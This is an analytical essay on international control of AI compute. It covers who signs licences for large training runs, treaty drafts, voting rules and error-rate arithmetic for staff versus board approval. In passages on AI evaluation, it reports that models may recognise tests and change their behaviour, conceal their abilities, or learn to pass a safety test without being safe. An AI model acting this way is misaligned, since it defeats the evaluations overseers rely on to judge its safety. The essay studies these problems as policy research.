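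Unanimity protects each approver from rules that the others write against it. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can become, and negotiations get slower as the number of approvers grows. Once a strict rule is in force, the most cautious approver can likewise stop the others from relaxing it. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system that a handful of powers control, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver.

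Choosing how many signatures an extension should need is hard. If one is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If an extension needs many signatures, a few approvers could withhold theirs until the others made concessions. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could do this to the third. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips, because a lockdown would then hurt only its rivals.

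Aarne and Petrie propose two technical defences against secret extensions. Chips could prove to outsiders which ruleset they were running and block any return to an older one, though a government could claim that the chips in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. Each approver's private key could also be kept in a tamper-proof processor that numbered every signature and blocked conflicting ones. The details of this second defence need further research.

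Some people might want any major power to be able to halt AI development, on the grounds that the whole world bears the risk. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips for research and development, so that a deadlock would not also stop finished AI systems that critical services depend on.

### Votes instead of vetoes

The main alternative is a k-of-n rule in which states hold votes, perhaps in different numbers. Some multinational companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. The other voters could combine against a large state. They might slow down a type of chip or model that it uses more than anyone else, out of hostility or to make it share its technology.

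A large state would therefore want enough votes to block new rules. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, as with signatures. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few. For example, if a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it, because holding only 33 would leave the others with the 67 they need.

Few states can hold enough votes to block a decision alone. At a threshold of 67 out of 100 votes, two states could hold the necessary 34 votes each, leaving 32, too few for a third veto. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces the blocking share to 26, so three states could have a veto. Giving five states a veto would require a threshold of at least 81. Adding vetoes this way moves the system closer to the unanimity it was supposed to avoid.

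Aarne and Petrie concentrate on approvers because they expect major states to insist on vetoes. But they see a case for a vote that no state can block, because a supermajority could then restrain a country that was becoming too powerful. Governments might accept this if none of them could tell which country that would be.

### Limits on the key holders

A fallback ruleset would reduce the damage approvers could do. When its rules expired, a chip would return to a more restrictive set that always allowed small computations, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. States might then accept a k-of-n rule more readily, because a state that lost a vote could refuse the new rules and keep the fallback. If the fallback allowed most uses other than advanced research, the system might not need extensions. But major states would probably not accept indefinite exclusion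 from advanced research, and the feature would be very difficult to build into early versions.

Another safeguard is a ratchet, which allows the rules to be loosened but never tightened. Designers could build one by letting owners decline updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more options. But a ratchet would prevent new restrictions when new dangers appeared, and owners could also decline security fixes. It would make most sense if governments started with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and relaxed them as they learned more.

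Aarne and Petrie propose that changing the rules should require signatures from all of several major states (n-of-n), but suggest that a licence could need a signature from only one of them (1-of-n). Disabling someone's chips would then require all of these states to agree. Each state would be protected from its rivals, because it could block any new rule and license its own companies. The licences could therefore not restrain a laboratory backed by any of these governments, only users whom none of them would support, such as smugglers with stolen chips.

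This is a problem for one use Aarne and Petrie have in mind. A government might report that some chips had gone missing and then use them in secret. Other states would feel safer if they could be sure nobody would license those chips. Under a 1-of-n rule, the government that reported the loss could license them itself, unless the others could see every licence it signed.

Governments could also manage without keys. In a verification-based agreement, chips would prove what their owners had used them for, but the hardware would not prevent a forbidden training run. Each state would have to respond to violations by other means. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, and support this with a simple model.

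In the model, two blocs either keep the agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If d is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth W × (1 − d) × w on average. The agreement holds if this is less than 1. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a bloc should cheat only if w is at least 74 per cent.

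When chips only report what they do, the other bloc can start racing as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps the cheat's chance of winning closer to 50 per cent. With enforced rules, a bloc that secretly broke its own locks would gain a longer lead, because the rules would still limit its rival's chips. This conclusion is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56 per cent chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

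Whoever designs a chip's licensing mechanism shares in the key holder's power. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc design the processors that control a rival bloc's chips, since the designer could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to switch those chips off. They suggest that the two blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs.

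### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The treaty would stop such work, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a run of 3 × 10²⁶ would be 300 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and 16 H100 chips could do 10²² operations in about a week.

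The draft creates a staff, the Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General. An Executive Council sits above it, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can dismiss them early. Council members pay the regular budget. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto a staff decision. The Council may invite other countries to join its discussions and could later admit more members.

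Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as reflecting who matters in AI. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so neither country would accept limits without the other. They also want the rules to change quickly when the technology does, which is easier when few parties have to agree.

The staff would have more freedom than the IAEA's. They would keep the list of permitted training techniques and could order a pause if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them, and a single member could block approval.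 The article that creates this power has no rule on whether the Director-General could issue the same change again.

Before each training run, the government concerned would give the staff the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. The staff could not approve the run themselves. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the site, would have to approve it in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. If a French laboratory wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, the United States or China could stop it, but France would have no say in the approval.

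This is a written 2-of-2 rule, with no compute key. Scher and colleagues want members to develop tamper-resistant controls for chips but think inspectors would at first need physical access. Until those controls are ready, their proposal would bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection.

Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's Board of Governors as the model for their Council. In both systems, a political body appoints the head of a technical staff and supervises the work. But unlike the Council, the IAEA's Board gives no member a veto. IAEA inspectors take no instructions from governments, whereas the American and Chinese inspectors under the proposal would represent theirs and decide whether a run could start. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, representatives of the member states would also staff the division that controls research.

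The consensus rule would make it hard to act against either founder. If the draft's general voting rule applied to the Council's rulings on alleged violations, a ruling against China would need China's consent. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, could find Iran non-compliant over the objections of Russia and China. The draft's rule would also let China block a challenge inspection of a Chinese site, whereas a state accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot vote on whether an inspection goes ahead.

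Enforcement against a founder would therefore depend on action outside the Council. The United States and China would each keep using their own intelligence services to check on the other. MIRI says that members with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, launch targeted cyber or military attacks. The Council would review such attacks, but they could go ahead even if it were deadlocked.

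### Proposals that leave the holder open

Other proposals explain how compute would be controlled in more detail than who would control it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards and monitor compliance. Countries that make advanced chips would agree not to export large numbers of them to states that did not meet the agency's standards. The export limits need no key, because chips become outdated so quickly that a country without new ones soon falls behind.

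Belfield would later add controls to the chips themselves. One is multiparty control, in which chips start a large training run only after all the parties have cryptographically approved it. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto". The parties would depend on who joins the agency, and Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. OpenAI, by contrast, called in May 2026 for a US-led body that would include China.

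*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". A central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, would set how many operations each chip could perform and license further use once a chip reached its limit. The same authority would both set the rule and grant permission.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model during training so that it cannot run outside authorised hardware without a decryption key. The key holder could be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators, and several parties might have to release the model jointly. A consortium of evaluators would resemble an expert staff with its own key. But this key would control the model's release, not its training, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the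 laboratory could still misuse the model internally.

Petrie's off-switch design leaves open who authorises the chips, but recommends that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use a key. This would protect the key from thieves, who could use it to issue unlimited licences. Three offices of one regulator might be enough for that purpose. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie also wants encrypted backups in different parts of the world.

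Poorer countries have reason to fear a system in which only rich ones check compliance. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, could host authorities that verify chips' compliance and handle disputes. Chips would report to the relevant authority at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once.

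The table compares the main allocations.

| Proposal | Who changes the rules? | Who permits a large run? | What if they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulesets in chips, with approvers | All approvers together | The chips apply the rules, and any one major state could sign a licence if the system uses them | A majority can extend the old rules, otherwise the chips lock |
| Rulesets in chips, with votes | Any group with k of the n votes | As above | States without enough votes for a new rule keep the old one until it expires |
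| US–China draft treaty | The staff, subject to either country's veto | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The run does not start, and emergency rules lapse after 30 days |
| Multiparty control among allies | The parties to the chip agreement | All parties to the control | The run does not start |
| Compute Pause Button | A central authority | The same authority | The chips stop or slow down when the allowance runs out |

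### What a key holder can measure

Some of the facts behind a licence are as easy to count as kilograms of uranium. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, convert them into H100 equivalents by speed, and estimate the operations in a planned run. Even these measurements need conventions, because chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would count either the total operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever was higher.

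Inspectors could also test whether the chips were genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory produced n compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices and 95 per cent for 3,000. This would protect well against a secret training cluster, which needs many chips, but would do little to stop the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

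Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could try to avoid a threshold by splitting one large run into many small ones. Inspectors would then have to decide whether ten runs in ten buildings were one project, which they could not do by counting.

The harder problem is that the number of operations is only a proxy for what governments care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Belfield adds that people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even release, when the model may already have done harm or been stolen. A limit on computing can still take effect before the model exists.

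A fixed limit becomes less strict over time, however, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues report that, on historical trends, it falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four, and their treaty would require no approval below 10²². Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing requirement by a factor of about seven.

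The IAEA's threshold for plutonium does not have this problem, because the amount needed for a bomb does not shrink by two-thirds every year. If AI approvers could not agree on a new threshold and kept extending the old one, the limit would become weaker each year without a vote to weaken it. One approver who doubted that the danger was real could cause this by not agreeing to a new threshold.

MIRI's draft would forbid research into more efficient training and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators revise the compute threshold quickly, with advice from an expert panel. Regulators could lower the threshold when a model reached a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. They could use the tests to track how fast efficiency was improving, but would still have to decide which level of ability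 was too dangerous to allow.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that people who want an "IAEA for AI" tend to copy the institution without the physical measurements that make it work. The IAEA's reports carry weight because inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of nuclear material. AI evaluators can show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one.

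The inspector's own ability also matters more than in nuclear inspection. A technician can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb, but Rost points out that AI evaluators must test models that may outperform them at the tasks being tested. Unlike a uranium sample, a model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

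The argument is part of Rost's comparison of six oversight systems. Rost rated the systems alone and offers the comparison as a source of hypotheses. The points about testing do not depend on those ratings, but they make the contrast with nuclear inspection look a little sharper than it is, because the IAEA cannot prove a negative either. Inspectors who account for all declared uranium may still miss an undeclared plant, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

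In most countries, the material declared to the IAEA roughly matches its measurements, so a failure to verify is unusual and gives the Board useful evidence. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, which lets the Board act on such a failure, relies on this baseline. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, could truthfully report for every advanced model that it was unable to rule out dangerous abilities. A board would have to refuse every licence if it treated such reports as grounds for refusal, and would need some other standard if it ignored them.

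Staff findings that a model is dangerous would therefore be much stronger than findings that it is safe. If evaluators got a model to write a working cyberattack, other experts could repeat the test and confirm the result. If the evaluators found nothing, the model might be harmless, or they might have asked the wrong questions. In the example of the laboratory with five required safety tests, inspectors could establish that it had completed all five, but whether five were enough would remain a matter of opinion. The key holder would have to choose which opinion to act on.

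Britain's AI Security Institute has only the fact-finding role. It tests advanced models before release and publishes its results. Rost notes that in early 2026 it still depended on companies being willing to provide access, and it could neither require changes nor block a release. Rost thinks a law making evaluation compulsory would solve only part of the problem, since a model might still conceal its abilities.

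Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against three common criticisms. The first is that governments do not agree about the risks as they did in 1957. Belfield replies that the major states already see advanced AI as a possible security threat, and that evaluations will supply better evidence. The second criticism is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training is physical, and that on the trends Belfield describes, the largest run in 2030 would use tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power, as much power as a city of a million people uses. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which Belfield rejects, citing its success in building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance.

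The reply about physical infrastructure is convincing, but it supports only the part of the comparison about counting. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that used as much power as a city and check its chips, but they would not learn from this how dangerous the resulting model was. Rost's objection applies to the hope that evaluations will settle the disagreement about risk, because a clean result would not reassure a government that already suspected the worst.

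*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it is harder to detect and changes faster than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that many of the reviewed works use nuclear history to describe strategic problems more precisely, to learn what is unlikely to work for AI, and to get ambitious ideas considered, without assuming that the two technologies are alike.

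The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, came close to giving an international staff the only key. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it suspected that the plan would make American dominance permanent, and rivals would probably regard any AI proposal with the same effect as unfair. China could raise this objection to a US-led agency, even if the agency's staff were impartial. MIRI's draft avoids the objection by giving China the same veto as the United States, though every other country would have reason to object.

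## Should staff, states or both hold an AI compute key?

States that agreed to license large training runs could give the licence key to their agency's staff or to its board of governments. They could also make two keys and have the chips require both signatures or accept either one. These arrangements differ in how many honest mistakes they let through, and one that lets through few can still be vulnerable to people acting in bad faith.

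### Honest mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of reviewers changes the mistakes an organisation makes. Each reviewer sometimes accepts a bad project or rejects a good one. Requiring two reviewers to approve a project lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones. If a second reviewer can approve a project that the first rejected, more good and bad projects get through. They compared bureaucracies with markets, but the same arithmetic applies to licences.

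Suppose the agency receives 2,000 requests for training runs, one in twenty of them dangerous. The staff wrongly permit 10 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the safe ones. The board knows less about AI and has more political distractions, so it wrongly permits 20 per cent and wrongly refuses 30 per cent. The staff and the board make their mistakes independently. These four error rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

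| Who must sign | Dangerous runs permitted, out of 100 | Safe runs refused, out of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 10 (10%) | 190 (10%) |
| Board alone | 20 (20%) | 570 (30%) |
| Both | 2 (2%) | 703 (37%) |
| Either | 28 (28%) | 57 (3%) |

When both must sign, the agency approves a dangerous run only if both reviewers are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent) and a safe run only if both are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent), so it refuses 37 per cent of safe runs. The board alone makes more errors of both kinds than the staff alone, but only because the example assumes that the staff judge better.

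The arrangements give different results only when the staff and the board disagree about a run. The staff would permit 521 runs that the board would refuse, and 8 of those are dangerous. Requiring both signatures stops these 8 but also 513 safe runs. It is better than leaving the decision to the staff only if permitting a dangerous run does more than about 64 times as much harm as refusing a safe one (513 ÷ 8).

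The board would permit 151 runs that the staff would refuse, 18 of them dangerous. Accepting either signature would therefore allow 133 more safe runs and 18 more dangerous ones than the staff alone would. That is worthwhile only if a wrong permission does less than about 7 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If it does between 7 and 64 times as much harm, the staff alone do best.

The figure of 64 depends heavily on the assumptions. It would rise to 334 if one request in a hundred were dangerous, and fall to 13.5 if one in five were. It would be 19 if the board judged as well as the staff.

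The assumption that staff would miss only 10 per cent of dangerous models is probably generous. Rost objected to the nuclear comparison because AI inspectors have nothing like plutonium to weigh, so they could easily miss more. Less accurate staff would strengthen the case for a second check. If they were as inaccurate as the board, a second signature would be worth having once a wrong permission did 25 times the harm of a wrong refusal.

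People's estimates of how many times worse a wrong permission is than a wrong refusal differ by many orders of magnitude. A wrong refusal might delay a laboratory by a few months and deprive its customers of a better product. Scher and colleagues fear that a wrong permission could lead to human extinction, which would make the ratio so high that the case for two signatures is overwhelming. Someone who thinks the worst likely result is a wave of cyberattacks that defenders could contain might put the ratio below 64.

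The board's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent of the staff's, because most governments rely on the staff's report. If the board copied the staff's answer half the time, requiring both signatures would permit 6 per cent of dangerous runs and refuse 23.5 per cent of safe ones. The break-even ratio would stay at 64, because copying halves both the number of dangerous runs the second signature stops and the number of safe runs it blocks. But a government that expected 2 per cent of dangerous runs to be permitted would face three times that rate.

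Requiring two signatures also makes more work for the board. If the staff decide first, the board must read the 1,720 requests they approved, or 430 at each meeting if it meets four times a year. If either signature is enough, the board only has to read the 280 requests the staff refused.

### More signatures, or fewer

A board is itself a group of reviewers and must choose how many members have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to k-of-n rules and found that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the number should grow more slowly than the committee.

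Under their formula, five independent reviewers who are each as accurate as the staff in the example should require three approvals until a wrong permission does 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Above that ratio they should require four, and only above about 13,900 should they require all five. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes requiring unanimity to change the chips' rules. That is hard to justify by accuracy alone unless the worst outcome is close to extinction, and the rule's main purpose is to protect the approvers from one another.

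At the other extreme, any one of several holders could grant a licence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each of several well-meaning agents can act alone, somebody will act more often than is best for everyone, because the most optimistic agent decides for the rest. If any one of five governments could license a run, and each independently permitted 10 per cent of dangerous runs by mistake, a dangerous run would get a licence 41 per cent of the time.

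The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair reason to tolerate people who publish or protest without permission, but a weaker reason to let one government license a dangerous training run on its own, because few unilateral acts in history could have harmed the whole world.

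### When reviewers know that somebody else will check

The error rates in the example are fixed, but real reviewers adjust to each other. In an earlier version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let the reviewers choose how strict to be. Those who knew that somebody would recheck their approvals set a lower standard than those whose approvals were final. A lower standard is sensible if the second reviewer really checks, but dangerous if the staff sign doubtful runs because they expect the board to stop them, while the board signs because the staff have already checked them.

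Nuclear plant security has a similar problem. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards can make a plant less secure because one fault can defeat several safeguards, guards can leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported the concerns about shared faults and guards leaving work to each other, but not the one about managers taking more risks.

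The staff and the board could both wrongly approve a compute licence if they relied on the same safety test and a model had learned to pass it without being safe. Requiring a second signature would then add no protection, even if all the signers were honest.

Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reports some evidence that extra security measures had harmful side effects at American nuclear plants after 2001. But he points out that Sagan's argument shows only that planners must think carefully about the size of a guard force, not that extra guards don't help. Similarly, a second AI compute key can help if its holder has different evidence or uses different tests from the first holder.

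### What the arithmetic leaves out

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers want the same thing and differ only in what they believe. A government has not made an error in their sense if it knowingly licenses a dangerous run because the laboratory is its own, or refuses a safe run to hurt a competitor.

A late licence can do as much damage as a refusal, and chips whose licences expire need permission repeatedly. A three-month training run with weekly licences would need about thirteen approvals. If the staff judged each renewal afresh and wrongly refused 10 per cent, a safe run would have a 25 per cent chance of finishing without interruption. If the staff and the states both had to sign, the chance would be 0.25 per cent. A real agency would mostly repeat its earlier answer, but renewals would still have to be close to automatic. Ansari lists the delay that approvals would add to the start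 of training among the unsolved problems of shared control.

The model also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A wrong permission could endanger people in every country, including those with no seat on the board. A wrong refusal hurts one laboratory and its home state. The board's 30 per cent might be an average of 5 per cent for laboratories in states with many friends and 55 per cent for the others. The total harm would be the same if the mistakes were spread evenly, but the second group of states would have good reason to leave.

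### Bad faith and deadlock

Four cases show how the arrangements behave when the problem is power or paralysis.

| Case | Staff alone | Board alone | Both must sign | Either may sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful member wants a run that the staff think dangerous | The run stops unless the staff give in | The run goes ahead if the member wins the vote | The run stops unless the staff give in | The run goes ahead if the member wins the vote |
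| A majority wants to lock out one state's chips | The chips keep running | The chips stop | The chips stop | The chips keep running |
| The head of the staff secretly favours one state | The head can license its runs and refuse its rivals' | The head can only slant the findings | The head can refuse rivals but cannot license alone | The head can license its runs but cannot refuse rivals alone |
| The board is deadlocked when licences expire | The chips keep running | The chips stop | The chips stop | The chips keep running |

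Who holds the key determines whom a powerful member must pressure to get a dangerous run approved. If the staff must sign, alone or with the board, the pressure falls on the Director General, who may depend on that member for a quarter of the budget. If the board can sign alone, the member needs 18 of 35 votes, and the staff's warning has no legal effect. No arrangement can stop a state that breaks the locks on chips it physically controls, though that takes time and other states may notice.

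Requiring both staff and the board to sign sounds like the most cautious rule, but it makes it easiest for a majority to lock out one state, because the board need not accuse that state of anything. Suppose renewal takes 18 of the board's 35 votes. If 18 members stay away or abstain, the state's licences lapse without any government voting against it. This board could punish a state by not voting, just as the IAEA's Board could spare South Korea by not voting.

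Aarne and Petrie describe region locks, which stop a chip from working unless it can prove it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever controlled the servers could choose where chips work but could not single out one owner's devices. This would protect a company from its rivals but not a country, because the controller could still stop chips from working there.

The head of the staff can do the most harm as the only signatory, but can still do harm without a key, because the head supervises the findings and a board that cannot check them will usually follow them. A public record of every licence would expose favours to one state but not obstruction of its rivals, since a refusal produces no signature. The record would also have to include the date of each application, so that outsiders could see, for example, that the staff took two days over one state's requests and six weeks over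 another's.

A deadlocked board would stop every licensed chip unless the staff could sign licences without it. Some licensing schemes would soften the effect. Ansari describes one in which chips fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance when the licence expires. A hospital might still run a small diagnostic model at that speed, but a three-month training run would take 25 years.

None of the four arrangements does well in every case. Requiring both signatures protects against people who want to run something dangerous, but not against people who want to stop something harmless. Accepting either signature does the reverse. Giving the key to the staff alone does best in theory, but only as long as the head of the staff is honest.

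### Giving each act its own holder

The arrangements fail partly because whoever signs the licence controls everything that goes into it. The agency could instead divide the five acts in a licence application among different people.

| Act | Holder | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Member states | Sign rules in advance that apply to every applicant |
| Finding the facts | Inspectors | Sign a report on the run, but no licences |
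| Judging whether the run meets the rule | A panel of staff lawyers and engineers | Certify the run, or object on grounds listed in the rule |
| Choosing a response to an objection | The Director General, then the board | Suspend for up to 30 days, after which the board confirms or reverses |
| Carrying out the decision | A separate key office | Sign weekly licences for certified runs |

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations but has lost the log of its fifth safety test. The states' rule requires five documented tests. The inspectors report that they could verify only four, the panel objects, and the Director General suspends the application. If the laboratory repeats the test in the second week, the panel certifies the run and the key office signs without any vote. The board has to decide only if the laboratory disputes the objection or cannot fix the problem.

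The design needs more than one kind of key. The states' keys would sign the rules, and each set of rules would name the staff key whose licences the chips should accept. If thieves or a corrupt official took that key, the states could replace it by signing new rules. The board would also need its own licence key, because otherwise the staff could block the board from reversing their decisions by refusing to sign the licence.

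If the board can license any run that the staff refuse, the agency is back to the arrangement in which either may sign, and with the invented figures 28 per cent of dangerous runs would get through. The agency can avoid this by making reversal harder than an ordinary decision, for instance by requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 24 out of 35. Suppose that under this rule the board reversed only 5 per cent of the staff's correct refusals and 40 per cent of their mistaken ones. The agency would then permit 14 or 15 of the 100 dangerous runs and refuse 114 of the 1,900 safe ones. It would still permit more dangerous runs than the staff alone would, so the case for dividing the keys rests on resisting abuse rather than on accuracy.

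Divided keys help in all four test cases. The powerful member would need 24 votes, cast openly against a signed report. The majority that wanted to lock out a state could not do so by staying away, because the key office would keep signing. A biased Director General could delay a rival's run but could not license a friend's without a report, a certificate and the key office's signature. A deadlocked board would hold up only the disputed runs.

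The protection against lockouts is weakest for small states. A majority could try to write a rule that harmed one country's chips. The major powers could block such a rule because the approvers must be unanimous, but a state that was not an approver would have no veto. Aarne and Petrie would like rules that forbid future rules from favouring or harming particular states, but they say that nobody knows how to express this precisely enough for a chip to check. They also suggest that some uses, such as running a model that authorities have confirmed to be safe, could stay permitted permanently once approved. That would keep a small country's existing services running, but not its research.

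### Can states write the rules in advance?

The computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so rules that states sign in advance will be out of date when staff apply them. If those who approve the rules cannot agree on a new threshold, staff will faithfully enforce one that no longer covers the abilities it was meant to control.

States could reduce this problem by signing a schedule of thresholds instead of a single number. The threshold might start at 10²⁶ and fall by a factor of three each year, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, unless the approvers agreed to change it. If they deadlocked, the rule would stay roughly as strict as it was, and governments that wanted looser limits would have to win a vote to change it. The schedule could still be wrong, since a single invention might suddenly cut the computing requirement. The staff would therefore also need an emergency power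 like the Director-General's in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Does a key make inspectors less trustworthy?

The IAEA's inspectors are credible partly because they have so little power. A staff that could stop a laboratory worth billions would attract more lobbying, more spies and more interest in who gets the top job. Governments lent technicians to UNSCOM to listen to Iraqi radio, and they would have a much stronger motive to place one in the office that holds an AI compute key.

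Separating the offices helps because anyone seeking a false licence would have to corrupt the inspectors, the panel and the key office, although any one of the three could still block a licence. The offices also need to be independent of each other. If the Director General hires and promotes the staff in all of them, capturing that one official may be enough to obtain a false licence. The board could appoint the heads of the three offices separately, for terms that end in different years. It could also split the staff key so that three of five officials in different cities had to sign.

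### Would the staff become a rubber stamp?

Staff may stop checking applications carefully if they did not write the rules and most applications are harmless. In the example, 95 per cent of requests are safe, and refusing one brings complaints from a company and its government. Staff would also learn which objections the board tends to reverse, and the panel might object only when it expected the board to agree, much as the IAEA's staff choose their wording with the Board's likely response in mind.

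In the 1985 version of the theory, staff have less reason to relax if their approvals are final. That is somewhat reassuring for this design, in which the board reviews only refusals. But because the board doesn't review approvals, nobody would catch a wrong one.

The agency could test the staff directly. Auditors could submit fake applications with hidden defects, such as a falsified log or a run split into parts to avoid the threshold, and count how many the panel certified. A panel that missed 10 per cent of defects would catch 30 planted defects in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that its true miss rate was lower. The test would cover only the kinds of defect the auditors had thought of, but it would replace some of the invented figures in the error model with measured ones.

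### Can a brief suspension do lasting harm?

If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, a thirty-day suspension that left 100,000 chips idle would cost a laboratory $144 million, and a rival might release its model first. A Director General who favoured the rival could impose such a suspension without making a false finding. Three suspensions in a row would last as long as a three-month training run.

The rules could allow only one suspension for each application, unless inspectors reported new facts. They could also require the head of the inspectors to co-sign the suspension and the reasons to be published immediately. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar limits on a power for institutions to veto military uses of AI research: triggers written in advance, collective decisions and a right of appeal. Its precedent is the American review boards that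 must approve medical experiments on people and can halt them. The paper concedes that some of these boards lack expertise, and that pressure from the host institution can weaken them despite their legal protection.

Compensating laboratories for mistaken suspensions would be fair, but it would make the staff more timid. An agency that had to pay $144 million whenever the board reversed a suspension would soon stop suspending anybody. Compensation would deter the staff less if the member states paid it from a separate fund.

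### Why give the last word to the board?

A sceptic could say that the design only postpones the politics. A large enough group of friendly governments could still reverse any refusal, and 12 members could keep a harmless run stopped by preventing the other side from reaching 24 votes.

Both dangers are real, but the board would have to act against a signed report, by a recorded vote and before a deadline. The IAEA's Board has never had to work under those conditions. It issued a chair's summary on South Korea, and it took 133 days to refer Iran after its 2005 verdict and 454 days after its 2025 verdict. The 12 members would also have less power than it seems, because a laboratory that corrected the defect would get its licence without them.

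If the board doesn't act on a staff decision, whether the decision stands should depend on what it stops. A refusal to allow a new training run should stand unless the board reverses it, since the delay mostly wastes time and money. A suspension of a system that hospitals or power companies already use should lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the board confirms it.

The board would also decide matters that go beyond a single licence. Gomes proposes sending serious or repeated violations to a multilateral body modelled on the IAEA's Board, and says states could respond with export controls or by cutting off access to shared computing resources. Staff should not choose these responses, because the choices require judgements about trade and diplomacy, and governments would have to carry them out.

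### Would states give any staff a key?

The most serious obstacle is that governments may never accept any of this. The IAEA can report a reactor but cannot switch it off, and its members designed it that way. The United States and China are unlikely to let an international official stop their leading laboratories, however narrow the rules. The IAEA's Director General can release uranium from its fuel bank under conditions that states fixed in advance, but this is only a partial precedent because the bank supplies countries with fuel they need, whereas a compute key could be used to take computing power away from them.

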